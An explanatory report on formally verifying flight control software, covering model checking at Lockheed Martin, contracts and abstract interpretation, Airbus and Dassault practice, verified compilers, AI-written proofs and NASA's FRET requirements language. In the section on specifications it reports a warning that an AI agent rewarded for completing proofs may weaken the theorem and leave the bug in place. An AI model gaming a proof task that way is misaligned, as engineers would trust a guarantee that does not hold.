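The US Air Force funded a direct comparison in a programme called CerTA FCS. The slides *Toward Practical Formal Analysis of Flight Control Systems* explain the financial motive. A full test programme could cost over $20 a minute, and a defect found in testing cost 15 times as much to fix as one found during design.

In Phase I, two teams examined part of the flight control software for an unmanned aircraft built by Lockheed Martin. This part, the redundancy manager, compared three copies of each sensor reading to detect faults. It had only 169 basic blocks, but the software contained a copy of it for each of the aircraft's ten control surfaces. One team used NuSMV and the other wrote tests from the same requirements. The teams communicated only through one Lockheed Martin engineer so that neither would influence the other.

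The model-checking team wrote 62 properties and found 12 errors. The testing team found none. Lockheed Martin classified the 12 as follows:

| Classification | Errors |
|---|---|
| Severity 3 | 4 |
| Severity 4 | 2 |
| Led to a change in the requirements | 2 |
| Duplicate of another error | 1 |
| Requirement not yet implemented in this release | 3 |

Only errors of severity 1 or 2 can affect the safety of flight, so none of the six errors with a severity grade was dangerous.

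The published accounts disagree about how much time the testing team spent. Miller and colleagues write that it spent "almost half as much time" as the model-checking team, but Miller's own paper has "almost half again as much time", or about one and a half times as much. Cofer and colleagues report that model checking took one-third less time than testing, which agrees with the figure in Miller's own paper, so the other version probably lost the word "again".

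Although the testers had more time, they did not run a comprehensive test programme, and Miller and colleagues give this as the main reason the testers found no errors. The three unimplemented requirements support that explanation, since thorough tests should have revealed the missing functions. The study is therefore weak evidence about what full certification testing would miss, but better evidence that model checking finds certain errors early and with little effort. Many of the 12 errors depended on intermittent or nearly simultaneous failures, and a tester would have had to think of each combination in advance.

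### Floating-point arithmetic

Phase II covered the effector blender, a much more numerical component that calculates commands for an aircraft's six control surfaces. Its model had more than 2,000 basic blocks and repeatedly manipulated a table of floating-point numbers. NuSMV could not handle this model, so the team used Prover.

Prover could handle integers and linear equations over real numbers, but not floating-point numbers. Treating floats as real numbers would have hidden errors such as overflow, and many of the blender's equations were not linear. The team instead multiplied each value by a scaling factor and converted it to an integer. With a factor of 100, for example, 0.011 and 0.014 both become 1. The tool could miss an error that occurs only when the two values differ, so the analysis was no longer sound.

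The analysis was still useful for finding errors, because the engineers could run each counterexample on the original model to see whether the fault was real. They found and corrected five design errors this way. But when the tool reported no violation, that did not prove the blender correct.

The blender was also too large to check whole. The team verified its smallest components with Prover and combined the results in proofs written by hand. The official requirements described the behaviour of the blender and the aircraft together, which was more than Prover could analyse. The team therefore chose a narrower property, that each of the six commands stays within limits the software computes as it runs.

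Some of these limits have since eased. Several modern solvers can model floating-point rounding exactly, so engineers no longer have to convert the numbers to integers. But large nonlinear calculations still take a lot of computation to check, as do the trigonometric functions common in navigation software. The pull-up logic that Mavridou and colleagues analysed, with its few conditions and short memory, is closer to what model checkers handle well.

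### From the model to the running code

A proof about a Simulink model applies to the aircraft's software only if the software behaves as the model does. The model checker analyzes one translation of the model, but the aircraft runs another, produced by a code generator and a compiler, and the two can differ. In the microwave oven example, safety depended on which of two transitions took priority. If the model checker's translator and the code generator ordered the priorities differently, the model checker could prove the oven safe even though the real one could cook with its door open.

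The synchronous model also assumes that each step finishes before the next inputs arrive. On the aircraft, this is true only if the processor completes its calculations within the cycle, which engineers have to show separately. Most avionics systems consist of several computers that are synchronous internally but exchange messages asynchronously. When Miller wrote, formal verification could generally cover only the individual components or a limited aspect of the whole system.

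Miller therefore recommends model checking to find design errors early and testing to show that the finished product works on its own hardware.

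## Mathematical proof about source code

Model checkers usually analyse a design model. Deductive proof and abstract interpretation can work directly on the source code, which removes one translation between what is analysed and the software that flies. They also handle arithmetic that a search based on binary decision diagrams cannot.

### Function contracts

A function contract consists of a precondition, which constrains the inputs, and a postcondition, which constrains the outputs. If the caller meets the precondition, the function must meet the postcondition. C. A. R. Hoare introduced the idea in 1969, and Bertrand Meyer gave it its modern form in the Eiffel programming language in the mid-1980s, as Moy and Ledinot recount.

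Flight control software often limits how fast a command can change. The following C function moves a command towards its target by at most 5 units per cycle:

```c
int limit(int prev, int target) {
    int step = target - prev;
    if (step > 5)  step = 5;
    if (step < -5) step = -5;
    return prev + step;
}
```

A suitable contract is:

- **Precondition:** `prev` and `target` both lie between −1000 and 1000.
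- **Postcondition:** the result is `prev + 5` if the target is more than 5 above `prev`, `prev − 5` if it is more than 5 below, and `target` otherwise.

For each path through the code, the proof tool works out the returned value in terms of the inputs and then generates one formula. Below, *p* and *t* stand for `prev` and `target`, *P* for the precondition, and *Q*(*r*) for the statement that *r* is the result the postcondition requires.

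| Path | Returned value | Formula to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first `if` applies | *p* + 5 | (*P* ∧ *t* − *p* > 5) → *Q*(*p* + 5) |
| Only the second `if` applies | *p* − 5 | (*P* ∧ *t* − *p* < −5) → *Q*(*p* − 5) |
| Neither applies | *p* + (*t* − *p*) | (*P* ∧ −5 ≤ *t* − *p* ≤ 5) → *Q*(*t*) |

A fourth path leads through both `if` statements, but no input can follow it, because 5 is not less than −5.

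Engineers call these formulas proof obligations, and say they "discharge" one when they prove it. The tool negates each formula and passes the negation to a solver. If no values satisfy the negation, the original formula is always true. If the programmer had forgotten the second `if`, the solver could return *p* = 0 and *t* = −100. With those values, the function would jump to −100 instead of moving to −5.

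The tool adds obligations for run-time errors. A signed 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, so a target of two billion and a previous command of minus two billion would make the subtraction overflow. The precondition rules this out, but the tool must then prove that every call to `limit` meets the precondition. For that it needs only the contract of `limit`, not its code, so engineers can prove a large program one function at a time.

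A loop may run any number of times, so the tool cannot list every path through it. The engineer instead supplies a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the first pass and that every pass preserves. For a loop that adds up sensor readings between −1000 and 1000, one invariant is that the sum of the first *i* readings lies between −1000*i* and 1000*i*. Proving an invariant uses the same induction as solver-based model checkers.

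### Abstract interpretation and false alarms

Abstract interpretation can check for run-time errors without contracts. In its simplest form, the analyser computes for each variable an interval containing every value it could take. The middle column of the table shows the result for `limit` when the inputs are between −1000 and 1000.

| After this line | Intervals only | With bounds on `prev + step` |
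|---|---|---|
| `step = target - prev` | `step` from −2000 to 2000 | sum from −1000 to 1000 |
| `if (step > 5) step = 5` | `step` from −2000 to 5 | sum from −1000 to 1000 |
| `if (step < -5) step = -5` | `step` from −5 to 5 | sum from −1000 to 1000 |
| `return prev + step` | result from −1005 to 1005 | result from −1000 to 1000 |

If the software calls `limit` again in the next cycle with the last result as `prev`, the interval analysis warns that the call may break the precondition, because it allows for a last result of 1005. This is a false alarm, since the real result always lies between `prev` and `target` and so cannot exceed 1000. The analysis gets 1005 by combining `prev = 1000` with `step = 5`, which would need a target above 1000.

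The problem gets worse with each cycle, which adds another 5 units to both ends of the range. To finish, an analyser has to stop following individual cycles and widen the range until it covers all of them. It may then warn of an overflow that can never happen.

A finer analysis also keeps bounds on the sums and differences of pairs of variables. After the first line, `prev + step` equals `target`, so it lies between −1000 and 1000. The first `if` reduces `step` to 5 only if `step` was at least 6, so `prev` was at most 994 and the new sum is at most 999. The same reasoning applies to the second `if` in the other direction, so the false alarm disappears. Specialists call this the octagon domain, because such bounds on two variables enclose a shape with up to eight sides. It takes a lot of computation, since a program with 1,000 variables has almost half a million pairs.

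Building a good analyser therefore depends largely on choosing which relationships to track. Moy and Ledinot give Astrée as a successful example. Its developers designed it to prove the absence of run-time errors in a restricted class of software, and it can be precise because they knew what that software looks like. Moy and Ledinot note that abstract interpretation usually gives too many false alarms on arbitrary programs.

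### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus began moving formal verification tools from research projects to its avionics teams in 2001. In 2002 it used Caveat, a proof tool for C, on low-level requirements of the A380, according to Military Embedded Systems. The proofs replaced unit tests, which run a single function on chosen inputs, so Airbus called the technique unit proof. It has three steps:

1. During detailed design, an engineer writes the low-level requirements as contracts and specifies which outputs may depend on which inputs.
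2. A programmer writes the C code.
3. A proof tool checks each function against its contract, and an engineer examines the results.

Airbus replaced some of the testing with unit proof on the A400M military transport and on the A380 and A350 airliners. The high-level requirements were still written in ordinary prose, so Airbus still tested the integrated software, including its timing and its interaction with the hardware. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it made maintenance easier. Their co-authors include an Airbus engineer, so this is partly the company's view of its own method.

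The early savings were limited. *Formalise to automate*, a 2018 Airbus paper by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, put verification at about 70% of development costs and rising. Most designs were still informal pseudo-code, so engineers had to prepare the input for the proof tools separately. The paper describes a new process in which developers write every low-level requirement in a formal language from the start. A compiler then turns each requirement into either a contract for Frama-C, a newer analysis platform for C, or the pass-or-fail check of a unit test.

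Engineers can prove one function and test the next without rewriting any requirements. Proof works for reasonably simple, well-typed C, and tests cover assembly code and less standard C. The people doing the proofs supply only loop invariants and hints for the proof obligations that solvers cannot discharge. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017) describes an industrial collaboration to automate more of this work in Frama-C. Astrée checks the same code for run-time errors.

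Airbus set a target of cutting the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. In 2018 it was introducing the process on all new avionics software projects. The slides *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (2020) still give unit proof as the method for C code, with unit testing as the backup.

### Robustness analysis at Dassault

The French manufacturer Dassault Aviation concentrated on abnormal inputs. In *Formal Verification of Hand-Coded Software*, Ledinot and Pariente (2006) described an early attempt to prove safety properties of hand-written C by adding assertions and passing the resulting proof obligations to theorem provers. Dassault later applied proof to flight control code for its Falcon business jets. A tool generates this code from graphical models, and the units analyzed averaged about 50,000 lines.

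Each unit had to satisfy a few hundred assertions, even with inputs outside their normal ranges. Most assertions bounded a value, such as the argument of a library function. Abstract interpretation in Frama-C proved about 85% of the assertions, and deductive proof handled the rest. The two methods complement each other in the rate limiter, where intervals alone cannot show that the result never exceeds 1000, but a solver can derive this from the contract in one step. The analysis also accounted for floating-point precision, so Dassault did not have to convert the numbers to integers, as Rockwell Collins had done to model-check the effector blender.

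An expert needed about a month to set up the analysis, including extra assertions about the numerical library functions. The manual review it replaced also took about a month, but engineers had to repeat it for every release. The analysis therefore saved no effort on the first release and roughly a person-month on each later one. The study does not measure what proof saves compared with testing, because Dassault had never tested these assertions, judging such tests costly and inconclusive.

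### SPARK

SPARK is a subset of the Ada language that leaves out features that would make proof impractical, and it has its own proof tools. Programmers write contracts as part of the code and can run them as checks during testing or prove them for all inputs. Teams often begin by proving that a program has no run-time errors, which needs few contracts, and prove functional correctness only for critical parts.

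*AdaCore and CMU Researchers Announce Collaboration around Formal Verification of Rust* (Barker, 2026) reports that SPARK Pro, AdaCore's commercial version of SPARK, has provided both kinds of proof for avionics, defence, space, rail and medical programmes. This is the vendor's own claim, and it does not specify how much of each programme's software was proved.

### From source code to executable code

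A proof about C or Ada source code is useful only if it also holds for the machine code. Compilers contain bugs, and even a correct compiler can produce code that the programmer did not expect. In C, signed integer overflow is undefined behaviour, so an optimising compiler may assume that it never happens. If a programmer tries to detect overflow by testing whether `prev + 5 < prev`, the compiler may delete the test.

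Developers have several ways to close the gap:

- **Traceability analysis** compares the machine code with the source. To make this practical, developers avoid language features that compile in complicated ways and choose compiler options that keep the program's structure intact. Airbus analysed the object code in this way to support its unit proofs.
- **Testing on the target computer** exercises the compiled program together with its hardware. It can expose faults in the compiler, the processor or the timing, but only on the inputs that testers choose.
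- **A verified compiler** comes with a proof that the machine code behaves as the source code prescribes.

The best-known verified compiler is CompCert, which compiles C. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes it as one of the first major successes in large-scale software verification. Its developers wrote the proof in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. They showed that the compiler translates each C construct correctly, then extended the result to whole programs by induction on program structure.

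CompCert's guarantee applies only to programs whose behaviour the C language defines. If a program reads beyond the end of an array, the theorem does not apply to what follows. Tools like Astrée can use abstract interpretation to prove that such errors never occur, which establishes the condition for the theorem to apply. The theorem also does not cover how long the machine code takes to run.

Airbus uses a verified compiler in its newer process, and Brahmi and colleagues write that this removes the need for the traceability analysis usually required at level A. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) reports that CompCert, a verified compiler, also improved the worst-case execution time of some Airbus software by 12%. A likely reason is that developers can turn on optimisations that would otherwise make the machine code too hard to trace.

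Another approach is to prove properties of the machine code directly, so that the proof does not depend on the compiler. Airbus has long done this for worst-case execution time and stack use. Functional properties were impractical to prove at this level when Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013, but AI has begun to change that.

### Proofs written by AI

The seL4 operating system kernel, which has about 8,700 lines of C, is the standard example of how much work a full proof used to take. Its machine-checked proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines for each line of C.

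Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries, produced with its partner Theorem. Anthropic started with existing fuzz tests, which run a library on many generated inputs to check for crashes, and turned the expected outcome of each test into a formal property of the compiled program. Its language model Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

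For each of 239 entry points, the theorem is that the test program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. It holds within these bounds:

- The program is machine code for a RISC-V processor, with a single thread, no dynamic linking and a fixed amount of memory.
- Linux and the processor behave as the formal model describes, so hardware faults are excluded.
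- Only the code that the test program can reach is covered. Other parts of the same library may still contain bugs.
- In some cases, the theorem applies to a version that Claude had first repaired.

Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proofs came to about 180 million lines, which is more than anyone could read, but nobody needs to read them. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

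The proofs for 123 libraries took weeks, far less than the 20 person-years spent on the seL4 kernel, but the two efforts proved different kinds of theorem. The seL4 proof establishes what the kernel does, while most of the library proofs establish only that a program does not crash, even if it returns a wrong answer. The library proofs do, however, apply to machine code, so they do not depend on a compiler. Claude also proved one result closer to the seL4 proof, that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to its published standard.

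Some of the bounds would matter less for flight software than for ordinary software, because flight programs often use fixed memory and no dynamic linking. But a flight control program repeats its cycle until someone switches it off, so the theorem would have to show that every cycle, rather than the whole program, "exits normally". The program's most important requirements also concern the commands it sends, which a no-crash theorem does not cover.

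*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete program for x86, the processor family used in most PCs. Language models produced the proof under expert guidance. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a method for verifying cryptographic code in Rust, a language whose compiler already prevents many memory errors. Conventional tools translate the code into the proof language Lean, and AI provers then complete the proofs. Because the translation follows fixed rules, it is easier to trust than one written by a language model.

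The most direct link to avionics is a collaboration on Verus that AdaCore and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University announced on 3 November 2026. Verus is an open-source tool that proves Rust functions correct against contracts, much as SPARK does for Ada. They plan to bring such proofs to high-integrity software, but the announcement does not report a finished proof of any flight program. Later that month, AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* presented GNAT Foundry, a product that combines AI-written code with SPARK proofs.

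### Why specifications become the scarce input

Anthropic could prove so much so quickly partly because the specifications already existed. "Does not crash" means the same thing for every library, and the fuzz tests defined where to check it. Zlib also had a written standard. Most functions in an aircraft have no such ready-made specification, so someone has to write down what each one should do.

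The rate limiter shows how much depends on that step. Suppose its postcondition required only that the result differ from `prev` by at most 5. A prover would accept a function that always returned `prev`, although the control surface would never move. And if no input could meet the precondition, the prover would accept any code.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification and modelling. They also point out that an AI agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem instead of finding the bug. More computing power helps with the proof because a checker can automatically reject failed attempts, but no equivalent checker can tell whether a contract matches what the engineers intended.

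The same shortage affects the search for bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A tool cannot check a program against a rule that nobody has written down.

Language models can draft the missing contracts, but the drafts need careful review. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of specifications that language models wrote for Verus. Some omitted assumptions about the inputs, some accepted wrong outputs, and some rejected correct ones. Other language models used to judge the specifications missed a quarter of these failures.

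## Turning English requirements into formal ones by hand

Most requirements for flight software start as English sentences. Before anyone can prove that a design meets them, an engineer has to rewrite them in logic, and the English often leaves out details that the formulas need.

### From a sentence to a formula

The Beaver autopilot's roll-hold rule is a typical case: a roll greater than 30 degrees when the mode engages must set the reference to 30 degrees in the same direction. To formalise it, an engineer has to do four things:

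1. **Find the signals behind the words.** "Greater than 30 degrees" covers a roll to either side, so it becomes `abs(roll_angle) > 30`, and "in the same direction" becomes `sign(roll_angle)`. The engineer then matches each variable to a signal in the design. The names rarely agree, because different people write the requirements and the models.
2. **Recover modes and timing.** Mavridou and colleagues first used a single variable for "roll hold mode engagement". That hid two facts: roll hold is a mode that lasts for a while, and the rule applies only at its first step.
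3. **Choose the operators.** "At the time of engagement" needs a past-time operator, to pick out a step where the mode is on and was off one step earlier.
4. **Record assumptions.** Another requirement limits the same autopilot's overshoot to 10% "in calm air". The formal version by Mavridou and colleagues does not mention the air, so somebody has to write that condition down separately.

The result for the roll-hold rule, with `first` again true only at the first step of the trace, is:

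`H((roll_hold ∧ (first ∨ Y ¬roll_hold)) → (abs(roll_angle) > 30 → reference = 30 × sign(roll_angle)))`

The model violated this formula. In the counterexample, the aircraft was rolled to −90 degrees when the mode engaged, but the reference was 0 instead of −30 because the model had stored the roll angle from the previous step. The team then wrote a version of the formula that requires the reference to equal the roll angle from the previous step, and the model checker proved it. That version describes the model accurately but omits the 30-degree limit on the reference. The team believes that the model is incomplete or wrong.

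Another research group had formalised the same sentence to say that whenever the roll angle is above 30 degrees, the reference is 30 degrees. Mavridou and colleagues object that this leaves out the time at which roll hold is engaged. Suppose the pilot engages roll hold at 10 degrees and a gust later rolls the aircraft to 35. The other group's formula would require the reference to jump to 30, but the English sentence does not.

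### Skills, effort and errors

The Lockheed Martin study needed a control engineer, a requirements expert and a verification expert. The first two wrote the formal requirements together. This required knowledge of control engineering, to define overshoot as `(roll - step)/step`, and of logic, to decide whether "if" refers to a moment or a period.

According to Bourbouh's slides, the team could not formalise a requirement that the autopilot's roll bandwidth be at least 0.5 radians per second. Bandwidth describes how fast an oscillation the autopilot can follow, which is hard to state as a condition on individual steps. Two other requirements remained unclear even with the control engineer's help.

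Few studies report how long the work takes. In *FRETting about Requirements*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2021) formalised 14 requirements for an aircraft engine controller. They met their industrial partner for an hour a month over ten months, with extra meetings as needed. In *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) report that validating 21 requirements from the aerospace company RTX took about 30 hours of discussion, or nearly an hour and a half each. At that rate, a thousand requirements would take over 1,400 hours, although recurring patterns should reduce the figure.

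Neither study measured how often people formalise a requirement wrongly. Farrell and colleagues do say that they had originally misunderstood some of the text.

### Specification patterns

One way to avoid mistakes is to reuse formulas that experts have worked out. In 1999, Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a catalogue of specification patterns for this purpose. Each pattern describes a common kind of property, such as "this never happens" or "this always follows that". The engineer chooses a pattern and a scope, such as the whole execution or the part before some event, and looks up the matching formula.

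The scope can make a large difference. For the whole execution, "a warning follows every fault" is simply `G(fault → F warning)`. If the warning has to come before landing, the formula becomes:

`F landing → ((fault → (¬landing U (warning ∧ ¬landing))) U landing)`

The catalogue saves the engineer from having to derive this, but the engineer still has to choose the right pattern and scope.

### EARS sentence templates

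The Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS) works on the English instead. Lúcio, Rahman and colleagues (2017), in *Just Formal Enough?*, describe it as a technique used by Rolls-Royce and many other organisations. It has five basic templates:

| Kind of requirement | Opening word | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always applies | none | The autopilot shall limit the roll angle to 45 degrees. |
| During a state | While | While the pilot is in control, the autopilot shall stay in standby. |
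| After an event | When | When the pilot selects standby, the autopilot shall release the controls. |
| Optional equipment | Where | Where the aircraft has a terrain sensor, the autopilot shall monitor it. |
| Unwanted event | If … then | If the sensor fails, then the autopilot shall warn the pilot. |

Engineers can combine the templates, so the pull-up requirement could become "While the pilot is not in control and the system is supported without failures, when the sensor exceeds its limits, the autopilot shall latch a pull-up." This separates the lasting conditions from the event that triggers the response. But EARS does not define "latch", so the sentence still does not specify when the pull-up starts or ends. Lúcio and colleagues built a tool that uses a glossary of controller terms to add some automatic analysis.

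### FRETish, field by field

Structured English goes further, because every sentence has one fixed translation into logic. NASA's version is FRETish, the input language of FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool. It draws on both EARS and the 1999 patterns, according to Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*. A standard FRETish sentence has up to six fields, in this order:

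| Field | What it specifies | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The part of the execution in which the rule applies | Everywhere, or before, during, after or outside a mode; "only" versions forbid the response elsewhere |
| Condition | What calls for a response | `upon`, `when` or `if`: the moment an expression becomes true; `whenever`: every step at which it is true |
| Component | The part of the system that must comply | Any name |
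| Shall | That the rule is binding | The word `shall` |
| Timing | When the response must hold | `immediately`, `at the next timepoint`, `always`, `never`, `eventually`, `until`, `before`, `for`, `within`, `after` |
| Response | What must be true | `satisfy` and a true-or-false expression |

FRET requires only the component, "shall" and the response. If the writer leaves out the scope, the requirement applies throughout the execution. If the writer leaves out the timing, it defaults to `eventually`, which sets no deadline.

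NASA's version of the pull-up requirement uses four of the six fields:

`FSM shall always satisfy (limits & autopilot) => pullup`

Here `FSM` is the autopilot's finite state machine, and `autopilot` is short for `!standby & !apfail & supported`. FRET translates the sentence into `H((limits ∧ autopilot) → pullup)`. This is the same-step reading, which loses the meaning of "latch". FRETish does not determine which reading is right, but the engineer can express other readings by choosing different fields. Below, `c` again stands for the whole condition, including `limits`, and the formulas use future-time notation where possible.

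| FRETish sentence | Equivalent formula |
|---|---|
| `FSM shall always satisfy c => pullup` | `G(c → pullup)` |
| `whenever c FSM shall at the next timepoint satisfy pullup` | `G(c → X pullup)` |
| `upon c FSM shall at the next timepoint satisfy pullup` | `G((c ∧ (Y ¬c ∨ first)) → X pullup)` |
| `whenever c FSM shall until standby satisfy pullup` | `G(c → (pullup W standby))` |

The last sentence latches the pull-up, but starts it in the same step as the alarm. A sentence has only one timing field, so it cannot combine `next` with `until`. The engineer can instead put the delay in the condition by writing `whenever preBool(false, c)`, which refers to the value of `c` one step earlier. *FRET Tutorial* (Pressburger, 2022) lists this function, which was not available for the Lockheed Martin study.

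Pressburger also shows how easily a natural-sounding sentence can go wrong. The English requirement is that an autopilot must maintain altitude whenever altitude hold is selected. The first attempt is:

`if altitude_hold_selected the altitude_hold_autopilot shall always satisfy maintain_altitude`

In FRETish, `if` marks the moment altitude hold is selected, and `always` means from then on. The autopilot would therefore have to maintain altitude forever, even after the pilot deselected it. The second attempt moves the condition into the response: `shall always satisfy if altitude_hold_selected then maintain_altitude`. The third limits the requirement to cruising mode.

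### How the fields become a formula

The choices of scope, condition and timing make up a template key. Eight scopes, two kinds of condition (none or `upon`) and ten timings originally gave 160 keys. Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues (2020), in *Generation of Formal Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, introduced a way to build the formula for each key from smaller parts, so that nobody has to write every formula by hand. Mavridou demonstrates it on the third version of the altitude requirement:

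1. The scope "in cruising mode" defines intervals. Each starts at the step where the mode becomes true (`LEFT`) and ends just before the step where it becomes false (`RIGHT`).
2. The timing "always" means that the response, `RES`, must hold at every step of the interval.
3. A general frame combines the two: `H(RIGHT → Y(RES S (LEFT ∧ RES)))`. Whenever an interval has just ended, the response must have held at every step since it began. A similar clause covers an interval that is still open when the trace ends.
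4. FRET simplifies the result to `H(MODE → RES)`.
5. FRET inserts the names from the sentence: `H(cruising → (altitude_hold → maintain_altitude))`.

FRET's developers run the first four steps in advance and store the results, so only the last step happens as the user types. Some keys don't simplify as well, and a requirement with a mode, a trigger and the timing "always" produces a formula more than a dozen lines long, which few engineers could write or check by hand.

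### Checking the translation

If FRET translated a sentence wrongly, any proof that relied on the translation would be about the wrong property, so its developers built an automatic check. One program generates traces, and a second works out from the definition of FRETish whether each trace should satisfy a given template. A model checker evaluates FRET's formula for that template on the same trace, and the two answers must agree. The developers also check that the past-time and future-time formulas for each template are equivalent.

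Mavridou and colleagues extended this check to the code that FRET exports to other tools, using 60,000 random traces. In one test, a response was required within two steps and occurred at step 2, but the exported code evaluated to false. The team traced the fault to its own definition of the timed "once" operator, which it had got wrong "despite our deep knowledge of temporal logic operators".

Testing with random traces can miss errors, so Conrad, Titolo and colleagues (2022) formalised FRETish in the theorem prover PVS and proved its translation correct in *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements*. The proof is organised by the fields of a FRETish sentence, so developers can extend it when the language grows.

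### Where the formulas go

For a Simulink model, FRET exports each requirement in CoCoSpec, an extension of Lustre for writing contracts. The pull-up requirement becomes one line:

`guarantee "FSM001" (limits and autopilot) => (pullup);`

Another NASA tool, CoCoSim, attaches the requirement to the model as a monitor and translates both into Lustre. The model checker Kind 2 then tries to prove that the monitor never reports a violation. If Kind 2 finds a counterexample, the engineer can replay it in Simulink or FRET's simulator.

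FRET's output can also go to Copilot, a framework that generates C code for monitoring a system as it runs. A tool called Ogma does the conversion. A Copilot monitor detects violations in the current execution but cannot prove that other executions have none.

NASA's *FRET* page offers the tool as open source, now in version 3.0. It also generates tests from requirements and checks whether requirements conflict.

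### Results on the Lockheed Martin problems

Mavridou and colleagues expressed 69 of the 74 Lockheed Martin requirements in FRETish. Of the other five, two were unclear, one was trivial and one was outside the scope of the model. The last one needed a condition that persists for 10 seconds, which FRETish could not express at the time. Pressburger's later tutorial lists a function for such conditions.

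The team used only 7 of the 112 templates then available, and about 75% of the formalisations were simple "shall always satisfy" rules. Some requirements still took a lot of writing. FRETish has no matrices, for example, so a requirement about the product of two three-by-three matrices became nine separate requirements.

Kind 2 analysed 64 of the requirements. It proved 23, found violations of 23 and reached no answer on 18, including all those for a neural network and a guidance algorithm. The team formalised 93% of the requirements but got a definite result for only 62%, which suggests that the numerical models were a greater obstacle than the English. However, the conditions favoured FRETish because the team included the tool's developers. The count also does not show how many of the 69 formalised requirements match what Lockheed Martin meant.

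### Results on an engine controller

Farrell and colleagues had not helped to develop FRET. Their partner, United Technologies Research Center in Ireland, gave them 14 English requirements, 20 test cases and a Simulink model of a controller for an airliner engine. The first requirement was that the controller must satisfy its control objectives under sensor faults while tracking pilot commands. The team began with a literal translation:

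`if ((sensorfaults) & (trackingPilotCommands)) Controller shall satisfy (controlObjectives)`

All 14 translations had this form. None specified a timing. Each required its response only "eventually", so a controller that met its objectives an hour late would comply.

The team then replaced the vague terms, using the test cases and the meetings:

| English phrase | Meaning in the detailed requirements |
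|---|---|
| Sensor faults | A reading is missing or too far from its nominal value |
| Tracking pilot commands | The pilot's input changes the thrust setting, and the thrust moves from one value, V1, to another, V2 |
| Control objectives | Settling time, overshoot and steady-state error stay within limits |
| Not mentioned | The rule starts when the gap between a reference value and the observed value exceeds one threshold, and ends when it falls below another |

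This produced 28 detailed requirements, all with an `until` clause, although the English has no equivalent. Much of the new detail came from the discussions rather than any existing document, so a logician working alone from the text could not have recovered it.

The partner checked the detailed requirements, but at least one problem remained. The condition includes the observed thrust being equal to V1, and the response includes it being equal to V2. With `until`, the response must hold from the step that triggers it, so the thrust would need both values at once, which is a contradiction unless V1 and V2 are equal. Farrell and colleagues explain that they expected the response to update the variable, and acknowledge that this "is not obvious" from the sentence, though a programmer might read it that way.

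### Adding probabilities

Some systems cannot guarantee a response every time. A camera-based detector, for example, will sometimes miss an obstacle on the runway. In December 2025, Mavridou, Farrell and their co-authors added an optional probability field to FRETish, just before the timing. One of the RTX requirements reads:

`whenever q_k RunwayIntrusionDetector shall with probability > 0.9999 within 10 ticks satisfy incursionDetected`

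Here `q_k` means that there is something on the runway. FRET translates the sentence into PCTL*, a probabilistic relative of CTL*:

`P≥1[G(q_k → P>0.9999[F≤10 incursionDetected])]`

The inner `P` applies only to the detection. If the probability covered the whole rule, a detector that never worked could still satisfy the requirement, as long as obstacles were rare enough.

The extension also introduced `whenever`, and the two additions together increased the number of templates from 160 to 560. The team repeated the automatic check with over 7,000 random probabilistic models and found another subtle error, in which a rule for a mode imposed no constraint if the mode never ended.

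The team could express 334 of 391 requirements, or 85%, including all 21 from RTX. The rest came from published studies and a public benchmark. Someone also has to read the English critically. For example, one RTX requirement specifies detection with a probability greater than "0.99%", which is less than one chance in a hundred, while the FRETish version has 0.9999.

### What FRETish cannot express

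Most of the 57 requirements that the team could not express involved time. FRETish can require a response within 2 seconds but not between 0.5 and 2 seconds after an event. It also cannot express an `until` whose end must come by a deadline, and it can nest temporal operators only in the combinations that its fields provide. A few requirements put one probability inside another, which the extension does not support.

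Farrell and colleagues also lacked the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", so they wrote `sensorValue(S)` to mean each of the engine's four sensors, which they call a slight abuse of notation. Without shared definitions, they had to repeat long conditions in many requirements and change each copy by hand.

### Learning another language

One objection to FRETish is that it replaces one unfamiliar language with another. *Requirements Formalization*, a note by Sexton and Gilhead (2014) of the engineering company Ricardo, lists ease of learning as something to consider with sentence templates. *Formal Requirements-Driven Verification*, from the European research project VALU3S, says that engineers must learn the intermediate language, but that this is a much lower burden than learning a formal one.

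Giannakopoulou and colleagues found that developers on a NASA mission needed help at first but soon became effective, because their requirements followed recurring patterns. The engine-controller partner called FRET "very easy to use" and said it "forces you to think about the actual meaning" of a requirement. RTX said the learning period was short, but warned that novices need more than intuition to handle conditions and modes.

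This evidence is biased because both industrial partners already knew formal methods. An engineer without that background might find FRETish harder, and its resemblance to English could keep them from noticing that they need help. They may see no reason to ask about "if altitude hold is selected, the autopilot shall always maintain altitude", as they would about a formula they couldn't read, such as `G(c → X pullup)`.

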